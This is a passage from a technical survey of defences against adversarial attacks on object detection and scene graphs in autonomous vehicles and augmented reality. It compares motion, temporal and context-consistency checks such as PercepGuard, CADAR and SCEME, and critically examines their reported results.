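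Part of the problem is that a bounding box shows motion relative to the camera. When a car with a camera follows another car at a constant 30 miles an hour, the front car's box hardly changes. The box of a pedestrian standing in front of a stopped car is also nearly constant, so an attacker who wants to pass one off as the other mainly has to change the box's shape. The speed of the car carrying the camera distinguishes the two situations, because a pedestrian can't move at 30 miles an hour.

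Man and colleagues therefore added two velocities to each box, the vehicle's own and the object's relative to the vehicle. They tested this version in the CARLA simulator against adaptive attackers who used the largest patch.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.88% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% |
| All three | 72.74% |

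The LiDAR supplied the relative velocity, which the network could also infer from changes in box size. Controlling the speed sensor helped the attacker much more than controlling the LiDAR.

The paper's headline figures, a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%, come from different tests. The 5% was measured on BDD100K without speed, and the 99% on CARLA, where the false positive rate was about 8% and adding velocities didn't lower it. The improvement from 86% to 99% is also between the two datasets, and CARLA had only three classes, so an easier task may explain part of it. The differences between the table's four rows are better evidence that speed matters, because all four use the same simulated data.

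For a road test, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and put a projector in the car behind it. They drove in a parking garage by day and night, and on a campus street at night. The monitor and projector showed either ordinary pictures of people and stop signs or patches optimised to make the object detector classify the truck as a person. Using the speed data, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%).

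Both misses involved pictures of people on the monitor while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible walking speed. PercepGuard caught every optimised patch, but these were only 20 by 20 pixels. In the earlier tests, even the version that didn't use speed had flagged 98.74% of adaptive attacks with patches that small. The road test didn't cover the 60-pixel patch, which had worked best, because Man and colleagues estimate that a large enough screen could cost $40,000.

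### Predicting where LiDAR objects should be

PercepGuard was designed for relabelled objects, a feature-level change. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, which instead uses motion to detect insertions. Its motion model uses the previous 20 LiDAR scans to predict the current scene as a grid viewed from above. Each cell has a category, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background.

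Meanwhile, an object detector finds objects in the current scan. 3D-TC2 projects each detected box onto the grid and finds the most common category among the cells inside it. If that category differs from the object's class, 3D-TC2 flags the object. A newly injected car has no history, so the cells under its box should mostly be background.

You et al. injected one false object, 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle, into each of 362 scans from the nuScenes driving dataset. They used two LiDAR object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The percentages of flagged objects below exclude injections that the detector didn't report.

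| Injected object | Flagged with PointPillars | Flagged with SECOND | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.58% | 98.28% | about 92% |
| Pedestrian | 56.92% | 47.47% | about 77% |
| Cyclist | 95.01% | 45.77% | 94% to 97% |

The paper's summary gives a recall of 91% for cars. Recall normally means the share of attacks found, but the paper reports that share separately as 98%. It describes recall as how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects. If recall here means the share of genuine objects accepted, 3D-TC2 would flag about 8% of real cars as spoofed.

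The 95% for cyclists is probably misleading. In clean scans, 81% to 86% of the cells inside cars' boxes had the correct category, but only 1% to 10% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes did. A rule based on the most common category would therefore flag many real cyclists too, which is hard to reconcile with the high recall in the table.

The reported speed of 41 scans a second applies to PointPillars. SECOND needs 0.05 seconds per scan, which would limit the whole system to about 18 scans a second. Both figures are calculated from model speeds in earlier papers, and the models may run at different speeds on the computer used for the test.

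The biggest limitation is that every attack lasted only one scan. The LiDAR produces about 20 scans a second, so after one second of continuous injection, the motion model's entire history would include the false car. The model would then presumably predict the car, and the check would accept it. You et al. left such attacks to future work.

### Measuring motion with another sensor

PercepGuard's basic version takes both the class and the motion from the camera, so one attack can alter both. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, avoids this by comparing the class from a shore camera with motion measured by radar, in order to identify hostile uncrewed boats disguised as ordinary vessels. A disguised boat stays in the scene under the wrong label, so the disguise is also a feature-level change.

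The check sets limits for each class of vessel on speed and on closing rate, which is how quickly the vessel approaches a protected site. Reifschneider tested it on recorded tracks of ordinary vessels, replacing the last part of each with a simulated attack. Because the tracks came from the vessels' transponders, the test did not include real radar noise. The closing-rate limit flagged 94% to 95% of boats labelled as recreational that approached directly at 15 to 20 knots, while the speed limit flagged about 12%.

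The check still flagged 90% to 91% of the same attacks when it used a single closing-rate limit for every class, so the class contributed less than one might expect. Most of the check's success came from measuring motion relative to the site. A check on a street scene could do the same by measuring motion relative to the crossing or the car's path.

### False objects that stand still or move plausibly

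These results suggest that a class-motion check will rarely catch a false object that stands still, because lack of motion rarely contradicts a label. In video from a fixed camera, like the one at the South Carolina intersection, the box of a motionless false pedestrian doesn't change, but neither does the box of a real pedestrian waiting for the light. Real cars and bicycles can also stand still.

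A moving camera makes the check more useful. If an intruder pastes the pedestrian into the video at a fixed size and position, her box won't grow as the car approaches. A picture fixed to another vehicle also doesn't move as the real object would, and PercepGuard flagged every effective attack in which the truck displayed a stop sign.

A picture fixed to a wall or a billboard is harder to detect, because its box grows as the car approaches, though not always at the right rate. A half-size picture of a pedestrian at 10 metres has a box 85 pixels high, the same as a real pedestrian at 20 metres. After the car has driven 5 metres, the picture's box is 170 pixels high and the real pedestrian's is 113. A check that uses the car's speed could in principle detect this difference, but a life-size picture's box would grow exactly as a real pedestrian's does.

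False objects can also move plausibly. An intruder with access to the video stream could insert footage of a real pedestrian, whose motion would fit her class because it is a real person's. Man and colleagues excluded attackers who edit the video digitally. Their closest test let an attacker alter more than half of the image's pixels to disguise a car as a person. The version of their detector without speed caught only 42.35% of these attacks on BDD100K, while the version with speed caught 96.91% in CARLA. In both cases the attacker had to work around a real car's motion, which an attacker inserting a pedestrian would not have to do.

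A motion check can still make an attack slower or harder to carry out. In Reifschneider's simulations, boats approaching directly at 10 knots stayed below both limits for recreational vessels. The check flagged 27% of them, but only because of their ordinary motion before the simulated attack. At that speed, a boat needs more than half an hour to cover the last six nautical miles. An attacker who adds a false pedestrian to a video faces no comparable disadvantage, since pedestrians are expected to walk slowly.

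### Real objects with unusual motion

A pedestrian who sprints for a bus or rides an electric scooter may move more like a cyclist. If such cases are rare in the training data, the check will raise false alarms about real people. Reifschneider's two limits together flagged 4.9% of all ordinary encounters but 12.3% of those with recreational boats, whose motion varies widely. PercepGuard had a false positive rate of 17% on BDD100K when Man and colleagues trained it only on simulated driving.

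Man and colleagues recommend that, after an alarm, the system report the anomaly to the planning software and keep the object in the scene graph. If the system removed every flagged object, each false alarm would delete a real object, and an attacker could delete a pedestrian just by making her track look abnormal.

Unusual motion can also be the attack itself. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes attacks that confuse a tracker through the path a real object takes. The object's class and motion are both genuine, so checking whether they match may reveal nothing wrong.

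### Deleted objects and broken tracks

If an attacker deletes the pedestrian from every frame, PercepGuard has no sequence of boxes to classify and no label to compare it with. Man and colleagues therefore say that PercepGuard doesn't apply to object removal.

If the attacker removes a pedestrian halfway across the road, her track stops there. This is evidence of a deletion, but PercepGuard doesn't use it because its algorithm runs only when a new box arrives. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to notice an abrupt removal, but they didn't test this. The rule they describe examines only the boxes detected in the current scan, so 3D-TC2 would also need to search for predicted objects that have no box.

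*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a defence that looks for broken tracks. Its on-demand mode follows each object with a Kalman filter. A real object usually shrinks with distance or gradually passes out of sight before it disappears. If a tracked object vanishes without such a change, the system keeps predicting its position. If the object is still missing after three frames, the system runs up to ten randomly varied versions of the object detector and accepts only detections that match the predicted position.

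In outdoor tests with physical patches, attacks succeeded in 5.8% of frames with this three-frame wait. Waiting one frame lowered the success rate to 3.3%, but ordinary missed detections then activated the extra models almost every time. Waiting five frames raised the rate to 7.9%. A short wait is practical because a false alarm mainly wastes computing time. On a small onboard computer, the system processed 68.7 frames a second normally and 13.9 on average under attack.

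Three frames is also early enough to be useful. In a safety scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. An alarm on the fourth miss would leave ten frames to react.

A track can break even when no object has been deleted. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, shows that changing an object's label from car to motorcycle made one tracker start a new track. A check like PercepGuard then needs several new frames before it can test the new label.

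AdROD works partly because patches often fail at a distance. In Wu and colleagues' example, the object detector finds a patched stop sign from far away and loses it only as the car gets closer, so the sign already has a track. The roadside intruder can remove a pedestrian from the video before she has a track. Even if he starts later and her track breaks, running more object detectors can't recover her, because her pixels are no longer in the video. AdROD would eventually issue a warning and turn the extra models off, but it can also issue that warning after a false activation.

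To detect a deletion from the first frame, a system needs evidence of the object from outside the altered video. Reifschneider assumes a separate presence check, which raises an alarm when radar tracks a vessel that the camera doesn't detect. The check doesn't need to know the object's class or have an earlier camera detection, but the radar must be able to detect the object, and the system must match the two sensors' detections correctly. Reifschneider didn't test either condition, and both may be harder to meet for a pedestrian on a busy street than for a boat on open water.

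## Checking the scene graph itself over time

The checks described so far compare pixels, boxes or LiDAR points. A scene graph also describes what each object is and how it relates to the others, and it can include a rating of each object's importance. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this kind of information to build an attack detector called CADAR (Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality). They use the term "structural attack" for removals and additions in augmented reality.

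The attacker manipulates the virtual content that the victim sees through a headset or phone, for example by covering an exit sign with a blank virtual patch. CADAR builds its own graph from the video the victim sees. It doesn't inspect graphs made by other scene graph generators, so it would not detect someone editing one directly.

### How CADAR follows an object

CADAR prompts GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, with each frame and a description of the user's task. The model returns the relevant objects and relations, and two other models locate and outline the objects in the frame. Each node gets a text description, an importance score for the task, and a reasonability score from −3 to +3, which rates how plausible the object is in that scene.

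Each node also has three embeddings, one each for its name, description and image. CADAR uses them to decide whether a node in the new frame belongs to an existing track. For each kind of embedding m, it calculates how similar the track's earlier observations are to one another, with mean μ_m and standard deviation σ_m. It then calculates s_m, the average similarity between the new node and those earlier observations. The track is a candidate if

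|s_m − μ_m| ≤ σ_m for the name, the description and the image

If several tracks qualify, CADAR picks the one with the smallest total difference. If none qualifies, it starts a new track.

Suppose the earlier images of a pedestrian have an average similarity of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new image with an average similarity of 0.82 passes, and one with 0.75 fails. An image with 0.95 also fails, because the formula rejects unusually close matches as well as poor ones.

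The test is strict. If s_m varied as much as the individual similarities do and followed a bell curve, a real object would pass each of the three tests 68% of the time, and all three only about a third of the time if the tests were independent. But s_m is an average and should vary less, so the true rate is probably higher. Chen and colleagues don't report it.

Each track also has an activity level from 0 to 3, which reflects how recently CADAR detected the object. The level starts at 3, drops by one in each frame without a match, and rises by one in each frame with a match. At 0, CADAR treats the object as absent and stops trying to match it. A pedestrian who spends three frames behind a van therefore gets a new track when she reappears.

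### Testing for changed objects

Once a node has joined a track, CADAR checks whether its description or image has changed too much. It first reduces each embedding to the few directions in which the track's clean observations vary, keeping 99% of the variance. It then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance,

M = (z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c)

where z is the new embedding, c is the average of the clean ones and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the object normally varies little. With two directions whose standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.02, a deviation of 0.10 adds 1 to M in the first direction and 25 in the second. The limit for two directions at CADAR's 99% confidence level is 9.2.

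If the statistical assumptions hold, each test gives a false alarm on 1% of clean observations. The street scene has five objects and CADAR runs two tests on each, so almost 10% of clean frames would produce at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because a handful of earlier frames gives only a rough estimate of the covariance.

CADAR leaves flagged observations out of the clean reference. This stops an attacker from gradually shifting the reference toward a false appearance, but it also makes it hard to update the reference after a real change. If a traffic light is green in every reference frame and then turns red, CADAR may keep flagging it until it turns green again.

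The matching step also limits what this test can find. If an object's name, description or image changes greatly, CADAR may fail to match the node to its old track. It would then treat the altered object as new and the original as missing, so a feature-level change could trigger the removal rule.

CADAR applies the same kind of test to the text descriptions of relations. It would therefore detect a change from "cyclist, beside, car" to "cyclist, in front of, car" only if the new description were unusual, although this report counts the change as structural because it changes an edge.

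### Smoothing the ratings

Language models sometimes rate the same object differently. CADAR reduces this noise with a particle filter, a method that represents an uncertain quantity with a set of weighted samples. The samples are the object's earlier unflagged ratings, and those closest to the new rating get the most weight. CADAR draws from them at random according to their weights and replaces the new rating with the average of the draws. It does the same with the embeddings.

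Suppose the model rates an exit sign's importance at 8, 8, 9, 8 and 9 in five frames, then at 3 in the sixth. The smoothed rating must lie between 8 and 9, so one poor answer doesn't make the sign unimportant.

The same formula could keep a rating too low. Smoothing begins once a track has five unflagged observations, and the smoothed rating then stays within the range of the earlier ratings. A pedestrian who gets low importance scores while she waits on the pavement would keep them after stepping onto the crossing, for as long as her track lasts. If the removal rule uses the smoothed scores, it would not protect her while she crosses, when her importance should be highest.

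### The rules for removed and added objects

CADAR detects structural attacks with two rules instead of a statistical test. It reports a removal when an object that has had a high importance score is unmatched in both the current and previous frames. It reports an addition when a track began within the last two frames and has a reasonability score below a set limit.

The table applies these rules to the street scene, assuming that the matching makes no mistakes.

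| Event | CADAR reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attack deletes the pedestrian, who has a high importance score, for two frames | Removal | Correct |
| An attack deletes her from every other frame | Nothing | Missed attack |
| An attack deletes her before she enters the view | Nothing | Missed attack |
| An attack deletes the cyclist, who has a low importance score | Nothing | Missed attack |
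| An attack inserts a second pedestrian on the crossing | Nothing | Missed attack |
| The pedestrian reaches the pavement and leaves the view | Removal | False alarm |
| A van hides the pedestrian for two frames | Removal | False alarm |
| A real horse walks onto the crossing and gets a low reasonability score | Addition | False alarm |

In the alternating case, the pedestrian's activity level moves between 3 and 2, and she is never missing from two frames in a row. A program that reads one graph at a time would still find the crossing empty in half the frames.

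The second pedestrian goes unreported because pedestrians belong on crossings. CADAR checks whether a new object is plausible only during its first two frames, so the rule no longer applies if the language model rates the false pedestrian plausible at first and implausible later. She may not even count as new. Each node is matched to its best track separately, and nothing in the formula prevents two nodes from joining the same track, so both pedestrians could end up in one track if they look similar enough. This can also help an attacker hide a deletion, because if two similar pedestrians share a track and one is deleted, the other will keep the track active.

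Lowering the importance limit would protect the cyclist, but CADAR would then raise an alarm whenever a cyclist rode out of view. If 60 people an hour use the crossing and then leave the view, a rule that treats them all as important produces 60 false alarms an hour, even with perfect matching. The problem is worse with a headset, because a wearer who turns around loses sight of every important object at once. A check like AdROD, which allows for objects that shrink or gradually pass out of sight, would avoid some of these alarms. Failed matches would add more false alarms, as missed detections do for any rule that counts consecutive misses.

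The duration of the two-frame limit also depends on the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, it is about 0.07 seconds, while the recommended tracker settings keep a lost track for two seconds. If the language model could process only one frame a second, CADAR would need about two seconds to confirm a removal, and a shorter attack could be over by then.

### The 160 attack videos

Chen and colleagues tested CADAR on 160 attack videos, each about 5 to 10 seconds long, recorded with a Meta Quest 3 headset and a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone. The collection extends an earlier dataset and contains 41 removals, 35 additions, 40 changes to text, 30 changes to an object's appearance or position, and 14 mixtures. The attacks include altering motorway signs and hiding voltage warnings on live equipment.

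They made some of the videos by displaying virtual content over a background image on a monitor and filming the screen. They made the others by filming real surroundings through the headset and using a controller button to switch the virtual object on or off.

Both methods probably suit the two-frame rules, because the manipulation starts abruptly at a particular frame, after CADAR has processed clean frames of the scene, and nobody tried to evade the rules. In the monitor videos, the background is an image, so important objects are unlikely to leave the view or be hidden behind something else.

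The comparison systems were two general-purpose models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-o3, and two video classifiers that the researchers trained on the task.

| System | Overall accuracy | Overall F1 score | Unit of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADAR | 80.1% | 77.6% | Frame |
| Gemini 2.5 | 69.4% | 71.1% | Video |
| 3D ResNet | 42.4% | 40.3% | Video |
| ViViT | 41.1% | 36.3% | Video |
| GPT-o3 | 39.2% | 39.8% | Video |

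CADAR's lead of 10.7 points over Gemini is hard to interpret because one is scored per frame and the other per video. If an attack begins halfway through a video, a system that never raises an alarm classifies half of the frames correctly but gets the video wrong.

The averages are also inconsistent. CADAR's 80.1% is the plain average of its scores in six categories, four with a single type of attack and two with mixtures. The same calculation gives Gemini 65.1%, not the reported 69.4%. Across the four single types, CADAR averages 81.9% and Gemini 76.2%, so the lead shrinks to less than six points. The two trained classifiers' scores are all multiples of one seventh or one eighth, which suggests a test set of only seven or eight videos per attack type.

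Chen and colleagues don't give a false positive rate for CADAR. If the scoring only divides frames into attacked and clean ones, CADAR's accuracy and F1 score allow a rate anywhere from zero to about 30%. The rate would be about 18% if there were equal numbers of false alarms and missed attacks. That would be too high for an alarm that interrupts a headset user, but perhaps acceptable for a first stage that passes suspicious frames to a slower check.

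CADAR also locates the manipulation within the frame, with 68.0% accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the object detection and segmentation models, which have difficulty with complex scenes and unfamiliar objects.

All these results come from the August 2025 version. In the abstract of the November 2025 revision, Chen and colleagues call the experiments "preliminary" and claim "consistent advantages over existing approaches", but no longer mention the 10.7-point gain. The design is still a perception graph combined with a particle filter. Given the revision and the different scoring units, the August figures are better evidence that the method can work than of how much it improves on Gemini.

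### Comparing a frame with stored graphs

In September 2025, a group that included several of CADAR's developers published a smaller test in *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, whose system flags a frame when its graph lies too far from the reference graphs. The distance between an object's description and the corresponding description in the reference is

d = √(1 − similarity)

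where similarity is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The normal mean of 0.32 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.90, and the alarm threshold of 0.54 corresponds to about 0.71.

The test used ten reference frames and three attacks in one scene with an agricultural drone.

| Attack | Distance | Standard deviations above the normal mean |
|---|---|---|
| Altered route | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Fake control panel | 0.64 | 2.9 |
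| Deleted map | 1.00 | 6.2 |

The deleted map has the highest score, 6.2, but only because the method assigns a distance of 1 to every missing node, which gives (1.00 − 0.32) / 0.11. Any other deleted object would get the same score, and so would a real map that the language model omitted. The score is therefore not evidence that a deletion is easier to distinguish from an ordinary error.

The fake control panel's distance of 0.64 is harder to interpret. An added object with no counterpart in the reference graph should presumably also get a distance of 1, so the lower value suggests that the method compared the panel with something similar. If so, the method could compare a fake second pedestrian with the real one and give it a distance close to the normal 0.32.

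The standard deviation is also uncertain. If it was estimated from only ten independent distances, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.20. At 0.20, the deleted map would still be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the fake panel would be only 1.6 above and would not raise an alarm under the two-standard-deviation rule. Like CADAR, the method gives important objects more weight, so it protects unimportant ones less.

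### Confirming real changes on a building site

Some objects really appear or disappear, and a system with a persistent graph has to record these changes. Rotondi and colleagues distinguish short-term motion, such as a person walking past a robot, from long-term changes, such as furniture that someone moves while the robot is elsewhere. CADAR's removal rule doesn't make this distinction.

*T-ConSG* (Chen and Cho, 2026) presents a scene graph for construction sites, which a robot builds from LiDAR data alone. The graph has nodes for free space, static objects and moving objects, and a separate kind of node for events such as the installation or removal of a wall.

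The system divides the floor plan into small cells and keeps one map of cells it has observed as free and another of cells it has observed as part of a static object. A cell that appears in both maps may have changed. If the current LiDAR data show a surface there, the system treats the cell as a possible addition, and otherwise as a possible removal.

Each candidate cell has a counter that rises with consecutive observations of an installation and falls with consecutive observations of a removal. If the evidence switches, counting starts again in the opposite direction. With a limit of 5, for example, the system would need five installation observations in a row to confirm a cell. The set of confirmed cells must then stay the same for several more updates before the system changes the graph.

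Chen and Cho tested this in five simulated trials. In each, one section of wall disappeared and another appeared while the robot was looking elsewhere. When the robot returned, the system classified all ten changes correctly, and moving workers caused no false events. Ten changes is a small sample, though, and a system that was right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 20 attempts. Chen and Cho also compared maps from four monthly surveys of a real construction site, where the system recovered 77% to 94% of the static structures in the reference data.

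Chen and Cho didn't test any attacks, but the counters that protect the graph against brief errors would probably also stop an attack that lasts only a few updates. If false LiDAR returns kept producing a surface in the same cells for longer, the system would presumably confirm a new wall. In the simulation, a newly installed wall removed the relation indicating that the robot could reach a particular object, so a false wall could have the same effect.

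When an object stays missing, CADAR reports an attack after two frames, while T-ConSG accepts the absence as real once it has lasted long enough. How long an object is missing can separate a lasting change from a momentary error, but it can't show whether someone removed the object from the scene or only from the data.

An attack detector could use T-ConSG's distinction between space that the LiDAR has observed to be empty and space that it hasn't observed. Because of this distinction, a wall behind a parked lorry doesn't count as removed. Similarly, CADAR could raise an alarm about the pedestrian behind the van only when her expected position is visible and empty. This would prevent the false alarm while leaving the roadside attack detectable, because the intruder's replacement pixels show an empty crossing. The check would still need to predict where a walking pedestrian should be, and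 nobody has tested it in CADAR.

T-ConSG also records each confirmed change as an event, with its time and the area affected. If an attack deleted a wall from the graph, the removal event would remain, and a person or another sensor could check it later.

A graph could also store the probability that an object is still there, instead of either keeping or deleting the object. CADAR's activity level is a crude version of this because it drops step by step, but the removal rule doesn't use it. Rotondi and colleagues note that most systems maintain only one estimate of the state of the world and that representing uncertainty about it has received little attention. If a pedestrian passed behind a van, the graph could keep her as "probably present", and the program controlling a car could slow down without treating her disappearance as an attack or assuming that the crossing is empty.

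## Checking whether the objects fit together

Checks over time rely on unaltered earlier frames, but a system can check context consistency, which is whether an object fits its surroundings, in a single frame. This could help detect attacks that are present from the start, because a boat next to a stop sign is odd even if it has been there since the first frame.

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple check that accepts a list of detected objects if every pair of labels in it has appeared together in at least one training image. In the paper's example, "person, crosswalk, stop sign" passes. If an attacker relabels the crosswalk as a boat, the list fails because no training image contains both a boat and a stop sign.

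This rule cannot detect a deletion, because if every pair in a list is acceptable, every pair in a shorter version of the list is too. The rule also accepts a second pedestrian on the crossing if some training image contains two people.

### Learning the surroundings of each object

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adds a richer check, called SCEME, to the object detector Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them. SCEME connects all the proposed regions in a graph that also includes a node for the whole image. It uses four kinds of context for each region: other regions on the same object, other objects, the background, and the scene as a whole.

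Each region starts with a list of numbers, r, that describes its appearance. SCEME updates this description with messages from the other regions and from the whole scene. For each of these two sources, an update gate γ_u controls how much of the old description to keep, and a reset gate γ_r controls how much of it to use when combining it with the message. The region's context profile consists of its appearance and the four gates:

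x = [r, γ_u1, γ_u2, γ_r1, γ_r2]

The gates therefore record how the surroundings changed the region's description. For each class, Li and colleagues trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on the profiles of clean objects. If an attack makes Faster R-CNN report a stop sign as a speed limit sign, SCEME gives the sign's profile to the auto-encoder for speed limit signs. That network was trained on profiles from different surroundings, so it should rebuild this one poorly. SCEME raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. Another auto-encoder covers the background class, so SCEME can also examine regions where the object detector reports nothing.

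Li and colleagues tested three attacks: misclassification (a feature-level change), hiding (a deletion attack) and appearing (an insertion attack). They used still images from PASCAL VOC, which averages 2.3 objects per image, and MS COCO, which averages 7.7. The table gives the ROC-AUC for individual regions under digital attacks.

| Images and input to the auto-encoders | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
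|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, appearance only | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.828 |
| VOC, full context profile | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 |
| COCO, appearance only | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.810 |
| COCO, full context profile | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 |

Adding the gates improved the results by 0.04 to 0.08 for misclassification and appearing attacks, but by less than 0.01 for hiding attacks. The gates therefore contribute little to SCEME's excellent results on hiding attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the appearance features already contain some information about the surroundings.

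A likely explanation is that these attacks left the hidden object in the picture. Faster R-CNN classified the region as background, but it didn't look like background, so the auto-encoder reconstructed it poorly. If the roadside intruder replaces a pedestrian with earlier footage of the road, the region does show background, and SCEME would probably not flag it. Li and colleagues tested only perturbations, not replaced footage.

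Another test used 1,000 stop signs that the object detector had misclassified because of a perturbation. Context helped most when the false positive rate was kept low. At a rate of 0.1%, SCEME found 54% of the signs, compared with 33% for the version that used only appearance. At 10%, the two versions found 93% and 91%.

But these false positive rates are per region, and SCEME examines hundreds of regions in each image. With 300 regions and a rate of 0.1%, about 26% of clean images would produce at least one false alarm if the regions were independent. The true share is probably lower, because many regions overlap and their errors tend to occur together.

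SCEME can also flag an object that was not attacked. In one image, an attack on a horse changed a nearby person's context enough that SCEME flagged the person as well. Li and colleagues say this was rare.

### Writing the scene as a sentence

SCEME uses the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it doesn't work with a one-stage object detector such as YOLO. A year later, many of the same researchers presented SCENE-BERT, which removes this restriction because it needs only the detected classes and boxes (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*).

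SCENE-BERT divides the image into a grid of three by three cells. It turns each object into a "word" made of the object's class and the cell that contains its centre, so COCO's 80 classes give a vocabulary of 720 words. The street scene becomes a sentence of five words. A language model trained on sentences from clean images then hides one word at a time and predicts it from the others. If f_i is the model's confidence in the word that the object detector actually reported for object i, the score of the whole image is

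c = min(f_1, f_2, ..., f_n)

Suppose the five confidences in the street scene are 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The score is 0.20. If an attack relabels the car as a boat and the model's confidence in "boat" is 0.001, the score drops to 0.001 and the check raises an alarm.

A deleted object leaves no word to test, so deleting it can lower the score only by making a remaining object look less likely. This happens when the deleted object was an important clue to the others. Deletion can also raise the score. If a real horse on the crossing gets the lowest confidence, deleting it makes the scene look more normal.

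The results below are ROC-AUC values for whole images, so they are not directly comparable with SCEME's figures for regions. Feature Squeeze is an older method that simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the model's output changes.

| Images, object detector | Attack detector | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
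| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Feature Squeeze | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

On COCO, SCENE-BERT detected hidden objects barely better than chance, and worse than Feature Squeeze, which uses no context. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO images contain more objects, so hiding one usually changes the context very little. SCENE-BERT did much better on appearing attacks, but an object that appears at random is often out of place, and an attacker could choose one that fits. The tests also left out images with only one object, where there are no other objects to provide context.

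SCENE-BERT's sentences contain no relations such as "on" or "in front of", so it can miss a changed edge in the graph unless an object also moves to another cell of the grid. Yin and colleagues considered using scene graphs, which contain more information, but decided that scene graph generators were not yet accurate enough, even on clean images.

They acknowledge that SCENE-BERT doesn't detect context-consistent attacks, such as a bus relabelled as a car. They think a context check can complement, and need not replace, methods that examine individual objects or look for added and removed ones.

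### A crowd, a motorway and a group of cyclists

Suppose an attacker adds a pedestrian to a crowd. The rule based on pairs of labels accepts the result, and SCENE-BERT probably does too, because the people already present make another one easy to predict. SCEME might detect the addition if the attacker used a pattern that the object detector misclassifies as a person, since the region wouldn't look like other people. It would have much less evidence of the attack if the attacker pasted in footage of a real pedestrian.

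A stop sign is out of place on a motorway, but a context check may miss it if its input doesn't show what kind of road it is. COCO has classes for stop signs, cars and lorries, but none for motorways, so SCENE-BERT would receive a list such as "car, car, lorry, stop sign", which could equally describe a city street. SCEME has a better chance of detecting the sign because it also uses the background and the whole scene. A vision-language model could also recognise the motorway, and CADAR, the augmented reality system by Chen and colleagues, uses such a model to rate how plausible each object is.

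Even then, an odd combination does not prove an attack. Road workers hold up stop signs, and lorries carry them. Attacks are rare, so real signs like these could cause most of the alarms. The check would still be useful if an alarm only made the system consult a map or another sensor.

Removing one cyclist from a group is the hardest of the three cases to detect. A group of five cyclists is as normal as a group of six, and each remaining rider's presence can still be predicted from the others. A deletion is easier to notice if it leaves something unexplained, such as a bicycle moving without a rider, but a careful attacker would remove the bicycle too. In the street scene, deleting the pedestrian also leaves an ordinary scene, with a car waiting at a traffic light next to an empty crossing.

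### Attacks designed to keep the scene plausible

An adaptive attacker can also change the surroundings to match the attack. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested this against SCEME, which several of them had helped to create. Their attack tries to fool Faster R-CNN while keeping the context profiles close to those of clean images.

When attackers had full knowledge of SCEME, 57% to 86% of their attacks achieved both aims, depending on the type of attack and the images. Insertions were the hardest, succeeding in about six out of ten attempts. Attacks that ignored SCEME achieved both aims only 11% to 39% of the time. Attackers who knew SCEME's design but had to train a separate copy on similar data did nearly as well in most tests as those with full knowledge.

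The threshold in these tests already allowed false alarms on 10% of clean images, which is three a second for a camera recording 30 frames a second. A threshold with fewer false alarms would have missed even more attacks.

SCEME caught most of the ordinary hiding attacks, even though the paper says that hiding attacks generally don't violate context. The comparison without the gates suggests that SCEME caught them through the object's appearance instead.

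In one example, ADC relabelled a car as a television, and the object detector also reported part of the car park as a table. In another, it relabelled a car as a bicycle, and a false person appeared on top of it. Both attacks were meant as feature-level changes, but each also inserted a node to make the new label more believable. Nobody has tested ADC on video, where those extra objects could reveal the attack if they appeared suddenly or flickered.

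Cai and colleagues studied an attacker with less information, who can't see the victim system's output and gets only one attempt. Their attack relabels several objects at once so that every pair of new labels passes the co-occurrence rule. When the attacker used a different object detector from the victim's, 34% to 62% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 18% to 30% of attacks that ignored context. These figures are for changes of up to 50 colour levels out of 255, which people might well notice. With a limit of 10 levels, the success rates fell to 15% to 28% for the attacks that used context and 10% to 18% for those that ignored it. Cai and colleagues also assumed that the attacker used the same co-occurrence data as the victim, which they say is rarely the case in practice.

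The SCENE-BERT paper argues that such attacks are likely to do less harm. For example, a car that mistakes a bus for another car will probably still avoid it. This is reasonable when an attack swaps one class for a similar one, but it doesn't extend to structural attacks. Removing a pedestrian from a crossing leaves the scene consistent but could lead to a fatal collision, and adding a false one could make a car brake for no reason.

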